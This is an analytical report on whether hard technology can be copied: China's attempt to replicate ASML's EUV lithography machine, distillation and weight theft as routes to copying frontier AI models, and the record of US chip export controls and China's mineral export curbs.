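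The laboratory hired former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired, and gave them false names to use at work. Sources told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. Government documents from a recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. Signing bonuses for a hundred recruits at those rates would total $42 million to $70 million, less than a third of the $250 million price of one EUV machine. ASML has difficulty enforcing its confidentiality agreements in China. In 2019 it won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and still works in Beijing.

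The project gets its hardware by salvaging components from older ASML machines and buying second-hand parts, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates disassemble and reassemble lithography parts, earning a bonus when they succeed. A camera films each desk to try to record skills that only the graduates would otherwise have. Tupolev's engineers had the advantage of working from complete aircraft, whereas nothing public indicates that the Shenzhen laboratory has ever had a complete EUV machine.

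The prototype also fills nearly a whole factory floor. ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus, which the engineers failed to match. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the laboratory has struggled to obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes.

The account depends mainly on two unnamed people, though others support parts of it. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to questions. Canon, whose restricted components the project reportedly uses, said it was unaware of such reports. ASML told Reuters that replicating its technology was "no small feat". Its chief executive had said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years". He may have meant machines that a chipmaker would want to buy, so his estimate does not necessarily contradict a target of 2030.

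### Light, test patterns and profitable chips

A machine that makes EUV light also needs working mirrors, a patterned plate and a moving wafer table to print even a test pattern. To make chips at a profit, it must print more than a hundred wafers an hour, nearly every hour of the year.

| Stage | ASML | China |
|---|---|---|
| EUV light from a prototype | 2001 | early 2025, by Reuters' account |
| First working test chip | 2008 | goal of 2028, or 2030 |
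| Commercial chips at volume | 2019 | no public date |

AMD and IBM made the 2008 chip using an early ASML machine to print a single layer of wiring and older machines for the rest. The chip worked, but commercial production with EUV didn't begin until eleven years later. An announcement in 2028 that China has made a working chip with EUV could refer to something equally modest.

Most of the public evidence since the Reuters report concerns light sources from other Chinese organisations. Asia Times cites Chinese media reports of two teams developing sources in parallel. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a light source in Shanghai but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports the company's claims of more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous operation, which nobody outside the company has verified.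 The company expects bringing the source to market to take another three to five years.

ASML used sources of about 250 watts when volume production began, and it measures power after a mirror has collected the light. Langdao probably measured at the plasma, where the figure is higher. Its specifications support this, because a 1,000-watt laser that turns 2% of its energy into EUV light yields 20 watts before any losses. ASML rated an early production machine at 125 wafers an hour. If output scaled with power, a 15-watt source would expose seven or eight an hour. The actual number would be somewhat higher, because moving the wafers takes the same time at any power.

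A second start-up, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million in November 2026. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, the company uses solid-state lasers instead of the usual carbon dioxide lasers, mirrors assembled from many small pieces, and wider nozzles for the molten tin to reduce clogging. These changes may be improvements, but they may also be workarounds for parts that Chinese companies cannot buy or make. Its founder says the prototype is already good enough to inspect chips for defects and to develop light-sensitive coatings. This work would help Chinese chipmakers prepare for EUV before they have a machine that can print chip patterns.

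The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* cites The Wire China, which wrote in October that recent reports suggest China could soon clear one of its biggest hurdles. It is hard to know how much weight to give this without a power measurement, a printed pattern or an outside inspection.

### Advanced chips from older machines

Chinese companies already make fairly advanced chips without EUV. They use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines and expose the finest layers several times. TSMC also used DUV machines to make its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a newer Huawei phone processor and found that SMIC had packed the circuits more tightly than in its 7-nanometre process, though less tightly than TSMC and Samsung do at 5 nanometres.

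If the extra exposures add 30 steps and each step ruins 1% of the chips, the plant loses a quarter of its output. In February 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that close to 40% of Huawei's latest AI processors worked, up from 20% a year earlier. A wafer has room for about 80 processors of that size, so a 40% yield gives 32 good ones, while an 80% yield would give 64.

Production volumes were also small. The *Financial Times* reported that Huawei planned to make about 400,000 AI processors in 2025, while a US official told Congress in June that it could make no more than 200,000. By comparison, Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Some of Huawei's processors also contained silicon that TSMC had made. A government that puts security before profit can tolerate low yields, but they still mean it needs more machines, wafers and electricity for each working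 chip.

Second-hand DUV machines provide capacity and spare parts. Reuters reported that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment, and found that auctions in China had sold ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. The supply is limited to what other chipmakers discard, and a resold machine may need the manufacturer's help before it works properly again.

Reliance on foreign maintenance is therefore a weakness even where China already owns the machines. In October 2022, new American rules led Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to withdraw engineers from YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker, within days. YMTC kept producing chips, which suggests that a plant can run for some time with its own technicians and stocks of parts. Lithography machines may be harder to keep running without outside help. If a plant's lithography machines ran 70% of the time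 instead of 90%, its lithography capacity would fall by 22%.

China is closer to making its own DUV machines than its own EUV machines. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that SMIC was testing a DUV machine that Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up, had built with mostly Chinese components. A reliable domestic DUV machine would reduce China's dependence on ASML sooner than the Shenzhen prototype could, but it would not remove the cost of DUV's extra exposures.

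### What a newcomer saves, and what it must still learn

ASML took 18 years to get from a working prototype to commercial chips. China would reach volume production in about 2035 if the Shenzhen machine makes its first working chip in 2030 and the remaining work takes half the eleven years it took the rest of the industry. That would be ten years after the prototype first produced light, so recovered hardware and experienced recruits would save about eight years. The halving is a guess, and China could lose most of that time if it fails to match Zeiss's mirrors.

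Much of the benefit of recovered technology comes from knowing what worked. When ASML began developing EUV, the industry did not know whether it would ever be profitable, and early machines used two ways of making the light. A newcomer can start with the one that succeeded. Jeff Koch, an analyst at SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China's machine was "no doubt" technically feasible and that the only question was when.

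It is less clear that copying the machine would save money. ASML spent billions of euros developing the original, and China also has to replace Trumpf's lasers and Zeiss's mirrors. If 3,000 engineers cost $100,000 each a year, their pay alone comes to $3 billion over ten years. A copy might therefore cost as much as the original, and ASML will have moved on to better machines by the time the copy is ready.

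Chinese engineers mostly still have to learn how to keep quality high for long periods. They have to polish mirrors to Zeiss's standard again and again, keep tin off them for months, and find each machine's faults before they spoil a batch of wafers. Chipmakers then have to adjust hundreds of other steps to suit the new machine. They can hire people who have done this elsewhere, but some of the solutions will depend on Chinese materials and parts that no ASML veteran has used.

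If a fire destroyed ASML's main factory, a country allied with the Netherlands would start from a much better position than China. ASML would still have its drawings, thousands of engineers and its suppliers. Its customers would have roughly 270 working EUV machines, based on TSMC's estimate of its own share. Rebuilding might take several years, but far fewer than China needs.

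## Can a frontier model be copied instead of developed?

A trained model is much easier to copy than an EUV machine because it is a file of numbers, called weights. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models secret. A competitor that wants the same abilities must steal those weights or work less directly, by reading published research, starting from another developer's open weights, or training its own model on the secret model's answers.

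### What a copier gets

| Route | What the copier gets | What it must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods that worked for someone else | Code, data, computing capacity and tacit knowledge |
| Open weights | A finished model to run or train further | Chips, and usually the data and methods for a successor |
| Distillation | Part of another model's behaviour | A capable model to train, good questions and computing capacity |
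| Theft of weights | The whole finished model | Chips, software to run it, and the methods for a successor |
| Theft of trade secrets | Whatever the documents or code cover | People who can put them to use |

Every frontier developer relies on published research. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and OpenAI built the first GPT on it a year later. But papers rarely include the training data, and leading companies now publish less about their methods.

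Open weights save a developer the most work. The American software company Cursor acknowledged in March 2026 that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on an earlier Kimi model. Cursor still needed its own data and a lot of further training, but it skipped the expensive first stage of training.

The weights come without the computing capacity to run them, however. At one byte per weight, a single copy of K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Moonshot itself ran short of capacity and had to stop accepting new users within days of the launch, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

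### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer gives questions to a "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to respond in the same way. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean set out the best-known version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, it trains the student to minimise

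loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × ln p_student(v)

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. Suppose the text so far is "Yesterday the share price", and the teacher gives "rose", "fell" and "stalled" probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. A student that gives them 40%, 40% and 20% has a loss of 0.99. An exact match would bring the loss down to 0.80, its lowest possible value, and training adjusts the student's weights in that direction.

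An outsider usually sees only the teacher's finished answer, so it trains the student to make that answer more likely:

loss = −Σ ln p_student(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and the sum runs over the whole answer. One answer reveals less than a full set of probabilities, but over many answers the teacher's more likely tokens appear more often, so the student moves towards the teacher's probabilities.

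Imitation takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the teacher's developer has already done the search. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. With reinforcement learning, the model would need to generate about ten million tokens to find one success, and it would learn from each attempt only whether the answer was right. A student model given the teacher's solution needs only 10,000 tokens and can learn from every one of them.

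In its paper on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with training on a stronger model's output. It took an open model with 32 billion weights and trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On a difficult American mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47.0% and the second 72.6%. Far fewer examples can sometimes produce a large gain. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from a Google model, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. After training, the student model solved 15 of the competition's 30 problems, up from 8. It must already have learned most of the mathematics, since 1,000 examples are too few to teach that much.

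*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) describes student models trained to imitate ChatGPT. People rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the students hardly improved on tests of factual knowledge and other skills that the training examples barely covered. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without its knowledge. These students were small, and later distillation has worked much better on reasoning, but a student still learns mainly from the questions its developer thought to ask.

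An answer also doesn't reveal how the teacher's developer chose the training data, designed the rewards or kept thousands of chips working together. A company could copy every answer Claude gives to mathematics questions and still not know how to train the next Claude. But it can ask Claude for help with its own research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) claims that Alibaba used Claude to help build practice environments for reinforcement learning and to study new model designs. If so, Alibaba got some engineering skill as well as training data.

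### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of a fast follower. DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, and released R1 two months after that. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1, but o1 remained ahead on a test of graduate-level science.

DeepSeek later estimated that R1's reasoning training cost $294,000 in rented computing, on top of about $5.6 million for the model R1 was built on. Neither figure includes salaries, and the $5.6 million also excludes earlier experiments.

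Whether DeepSeek worked out OpenAI's method for itself is a separate question from whether it trained R1 on OpenAI's answers. The evidence for independent work is strongest for R1-Zero, which had no examples of reasoning to learn from. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University used a similar method on an open model and raised its score on the same competition from near zero to 50%. The method therefore works without o1's reasoning, which OpenAI had hidden from users. DeepSeek did have a hint when it rediscovered the method, because it already knew that OpenAI had succeeded.

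R1 itself is harder to judge, because DeepSeek also trained it on written examples that it did not publish. In January 2025 OpenAI said it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026). Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had made R1 by distillation. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples produced by OpenAI's models. It conceded that the underlying model had been trained on web pages containing AI-written text. DeepSeek most likely found the reasoning method largely by itself and trained on some text from OpenAI's models, but nobody outside DeepSeek can tell how much.

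### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed only about 150,000 of those exchanges to DeepSeek.

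The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September, Anthropic had raised the figure to 151 million between May and July. Either Alibaba's use surged that summer or Anthropic had traced more of the earlier traffic to it. The claims in Anthropic's September report cover different periods, so the last column below gives a daily average for each.

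| Developer | Exchanges claimed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

An exchange can be a one-line reply or a long program, and not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic believes Zhipu used most of its exchanges to tidy up answers it had already collected. The counts still give a rough idea of the cost. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens of output, they would have cost about $7.5 million at Anthropic's list price of $25 per million output tokens, ignoring charges for input. That is less than a tenth of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

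At the end of September, OpenAI made a much smaller claim against people associated with Moonshot (*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Ruberry, 2026). It counted up to 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users at the peak on 24 and 25 July, and found similar requests from over 15,000 users in total. Nobody had broken into its systems or accessed a database. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 a week before the peak, on 16 July, so most of the answers came too late to train it, though Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggests that the requests may have helped.

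The US government has gone further than the companies. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Some details are puzzling. CyberScoop's summary lists xAI's Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek used for R1 and another model, but xAI released Grok 4 six months after R1 came out.

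The agencies also say, as White House science adviser Michael Kratsios did in July, that Moonshot trained K3 on Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic had introduced Fable 5 only about five weeks before K3 came out, so Fable 5 could have contributed to the final stage of K3's training but hardly to the earlier ones. Anthropic's September report describes an attempt by Zhipu to use Fable, but none by Moonshot.

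### Replies and outside checks

China's embassy in Washington dismissed the White House's claims in April as "pure slander" (*White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*, PC Gamer). After the September advisory, the Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, and said developers everywhere use distillation (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li, 2026). Moonshot said K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

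Anthropic agrees that distillation itself is legitimate, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to secretly distilling someone else's model. The accusers are in an awkward position because writers and publishers accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission. Anthropic itself agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Fortune, 2026).

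Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies that made the accusations or from a government that wants to restrict Chinese AI. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected in July that nobody had published proof. A few outsiders have since examined K3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an American AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3 was trained on Claude's answers, but it could also have picked up the name from the many conversations with Claude on the web. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a study which found K3 unusually good at predicting Claude's reasoning, much better than another open Chinese model. That result is harder to explain by ordinary web text. Together with Anthropic's records, these checks make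 it likely that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, but they don't show how much worse K3 would have been without that training.

### The American response

In April, Kratsios promised that the government would help American companies identify distillation campaigns (AP, 2026). The day before, a House committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would require official assessments, create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The State Department sent a cable warning other countries about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (TechRadar, *‘Extraction and distillation’*). But the export controls in force that June did not cover unauthorised distillation, so the companies had to defend themselves (Osmonbekov, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, 2026).

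Safeguards against distillation may be working. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards had reduced the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). No outsider has confirmed this figure, and Anthropic can count only the attempts it detects.

### How far behind open models are

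In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. Each figure is roughly the time between a closed model reaching a given level and an open model matching it.

These figures may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally reliable at ordinary work. Companies also keep some of their best models from the public. Anthropic has not made its Mythos models generally available, so open models may lag further behind the best model in existence than behind the best one on sale. A four-month lag is also a larger gap in ability when progress is fast. If abilities doubled every four months, the best open model would have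 half the ability of the best closed one.

The lag also doesn't show how a follower caught up. Two open models could both be four months behind, one because its developer copied a closed model and the other because its developer did the same research slightly later. These developers would fare very differently if there were no closed model left to copy.

### Stolen weights and trade secrets

Stealing a model's weights would remove the lag. No court or official body appears to have found that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, although a successful thief would have good reason to hide the theft. The known leaks involved models that their developers had already shared. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that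 a customer's employee had leaked one of its older models.

Courts have dealt mainly with trade secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Prosecutors had first charged him in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions the case in its history of the dispute. Ding took thousands of pages describing the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, details that distillation could not have revealed. A company copying those data centres would still have had to get the chips made.

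In 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired its staff to obtain secrets. A federal judge dismissed the first complaint in February 2026 because it did not show misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to amend it. Such cases are hard to win when engineers can legally change jobs and take their experience with them.

### If the leaders stopped

Copying makes the field more robust against the loss of any one company. If OpenAI closed tomorrow, Kimi K3 and other open models would still be on thousands of disks, and users would lose several months of progress at most. Developers that follow the frontier would also still have other models to distill. The September advisory accuses Moonshot of distilling 18 American models.

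The outcome would be different if all the leading developers stopped at once. Anthropic argues that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". If so, the followers would soon run out of new abilities to copy, and how much they slowed would depend on how quickly they made discoveries of their own.

Suppose the followers are four months behind when the leaders stop, and take four months to reach the leaders' last models. If they then advance at the leaders' old pace, the field will be four months behind where it would have been had the leaders continued, measured two years after they stopped. At half that pace it will be 14 months behind, and at a quarter it will be 19 months behind.

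There is now some evidence about that pace. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. In late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described Chinese developers as short of both chips and model outputs.

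A delay of a few months at one company, reported by an unnamed source, is weak evidence about the long run. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. New American limits on renting chips abroad took effect on 19 November, so it will be hard to tell which restriction caused any later delay. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests one way to distinguish their effects. He expects the loss of distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of computing capacity to hurt the large training runs behind new flagships.

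R1-Zero and K3's architecture suggest that Chinese developers would keep advancing without American models to copy, though probably more slowly. Half the old pace seems more plausible than a complete stop, but this is a guess. So a joint pause by the leading American developers would probably slow their Chinese competitors too, at least at first. Chinese developers' dependence on American models may not last, because every safeguard that makes copying harder gives them more reason to invest in their own research.

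## What have governments achieved by cutting off supplies?

In a campaign that began in October 2022, the United States and several allies have tried to keep the best AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The latest step, American limits on rented computing, took effect in November 2026. China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths since 2023. Both sides used chokepoints, which are inputs with very few suppliers and no ready substitute, so their experience is the best available evidence of how much power a chokepoint gives.

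### Weaponized interdependence

Akimitsu traces the idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a large state can draw smaller ones into trading with it and then exploit their dependence. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extended the argument to networks. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose guards could see into every cell.

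One of their two case studies is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment messages. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks after American pressure and a European Union decision.

To cut off supplies, a state needs authority over the hub and institutions that can use that authority. The United States has no direct authority over ASML, but ASML's machines contain American parts. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) describes how the United States uses that dependence to press the Dutch government. China processes rare earths on its own territory, so it doesn't need an ally's consent.

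A government that requires export licences also learns who wants what, and in what quantity. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials were asking foreign buyers of rare earths for production details and customer lists.

In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition that lets an actor gain "a bargaining advantage". This suggests judging a cutoff both by what the other side can no longer build and by what it concedes to get the supply back. American officials mainly wanted their chip controls to limit what the other side could build, while China has had more success in winning concessions.

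### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, required licences for sales to China of the best accelerators and of tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia designed slower chips for China, and a year later BIS restricted those too. Japan and the Netherlands limited exports of some chipmaking tools in 2023. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its controls. In April 2025 BIS stopped sales of the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, but the government agreed to allow them again that July.

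In December 2025 President Trump went further and said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS would review such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026), the rule required independent tests in the United States and limited shipments to half the volume sold to American customers for domestic use. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff.

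Far fewer chips arrived than companies had asked to send:

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Applications, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| American approvals in the same period | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Obtained by several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 each |

The first two figures cover both the H200 and AMD's MI325X. They come from licence records that a House committee published in November, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The last two cover only the H200 and come from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

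No H200s had reached their buyers by May. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing approved the first imports in August, but James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that companies had to keep most of their US allowance outside mainland China.

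Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the three months to 25 October. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) gives its data-centre revenue as $107.6 billion, so the licensed sales were about 2% of it. At an illustrative $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, while the 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost $18 billion. Nvidia or its distributors therefore probably still owned most of the chips in Hong Kong, unless Reuters' sources overstated the number.

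On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China but gave no reason. Washington had approved the chips, but by then China had largely refused to accept them, according to a Georgetown University researcher cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

### What Chinese developers lost

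Before the controls tightened in 2023, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue from China and a few other restricted countries. By the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity.

The licence applications give another idea of what Chinese companies would have bought. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100. If all 3.4 million chips had joined the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies already owned, and everyone else had kept what they had at the end of 2025, China's share would have been

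(1 + 3.4) / (20 + 3.4) ≈ 19%

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million chips have been sold worldwide. The share based on that total is a generous estimate, because buyers who expect rationing ask for more than they need and the world total has since grown. The 879,000 approved chips would have raised the share to about 9%.

Huawei's domestic accelerators have filled only part of the gap. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. A shortage of memory may have kept it from meeting that target. Each accelerator needs eight stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei and its suppliers had collected about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the controls of December 2024, enough for 1.6 million accelerators. Once those ran out, Huawei would depend on CXMT, China's largest maker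 of DRAM, which SemiAnalysis expected to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for some 250,000 accelerators. Because of the stockpile, the memory controls probably had little effect on Huawei's output in their first year.

Chinese developers have described the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model attributes gaps in the model's general knowledge to its being trained with less computing than the leading closed models. Tencent said in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because it could not get enough chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said there was at most a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American developers within three to five years.

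Chinese models have fallen behind much less than Chinese hardware. Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Distillation and the free exchange of research partly explain why the gap is not larger. But a developer can also train one good model with a modest number of chips and then lack the capacity to serve its users, as Moonshot did after it launched Kimi K3. Comparing only the best models therefore misses part of the controls' effect.

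### How much got through

Chinese companies also obtained American-designed or Taiwanese-made chips that the controls were meant to block, as well as weaker ones they could buy legally. The last column below gives each estimate in H100-equivalents, based on rated speed.

| Route | Estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sales of Nvidia's H20, 2024 | about 1 million chips | 150,000 |
| Smuggled accelerators, 2024 | 140,000 chips | up to 140,000 |
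| Processors from TSMC that reached Huawei | 2 to 2.9 million | 590,000 to 860,000 |

The H20 figure is a mid-2024 forecast by SemiAnalysis. Answering users' questions depends heavily on fast memory, and the H20 has faster memory than the H100, so rated speed understates the H20's usefulness for this task.

The smuggling figure is the central estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, which gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips. Prosecutors have seen only part of this trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, perhaps 5,000 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over a much larger alleged scheme, in which a South-East Asian company bought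 about $2.5 billion of servers, many of them for China.

The largest entry is a screening failure at one factory. CSIS reported in 2025 that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than two million processors made by TSMC, and SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million. Each Huawei accelerator combines two of these processors, and CSIS thought about three-quarters of the accelerators survived packaging. If Huawei used them all, a large share of the accelerators that appear to be Chinese-made contain Taiwanese processors.

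Chinese chipmakers stocked up on tools too. They spent $38 billion in 2024 on machines from the five leading foreign makers, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House select committee on China. Most of these sales were legal, because the controls covered only certain machines and factories, and buyers had enough warning of each new round to buy before it took effect.

### Renting chips abroad

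A Chinese company that could not import accelerators could still rent them in another country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there for Chinese customers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS once advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023.

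The rule of November 2026 sets a limit in "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give a company based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units. In H100s, that is

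12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The training Meta did in 54 days on 16,384 H100s would take more than three years on 760. A Chinese company might rent smaller numbers of chips from many unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to train one large model that way. The supplier is also expected to keep records of who owns the data centre's customers, which extends the panopticon effect to companies that rent chips instead of buying them.

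The first effects came quickly. Samsung and TSMC held back some shipments to Chinese customers under another part of the rule, and Moonshot cancelled a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The rule gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence and exempts systems that recommend products or videos, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The full effect won't appear before the spring of 2027.

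Nobody has published a good count of the chips involved. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. That is at least four times what Nvidia would earn in a year from direct sales to China at the latest quarter's rate. Some of the loss might come from the rule's new licensing requirements for five other countries. But if the forecast is roughly right, Chinese developers had come to rely more on rented chips than on imported ones.

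### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, and recorded no exports of either metal that month. Foreign buyers had stocked up in July, and shipments resumed as officials issued licences. In December 2024, a day after a new round of American chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

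The month before, the US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, less than Nvidia now earns in three days. It expected gallium's price to rise by more than 150% and germanium's by 26%. Germanium actually rose from about $1,000 a kilogram in early 2023 to nearly $5,000 in September 2025, according to the *Financial Times*. Higher germanium prices hurt makers of infrared lenses much more than makers of accelerators, and no leading AI company has reported losing production because of a shortage of either metal.

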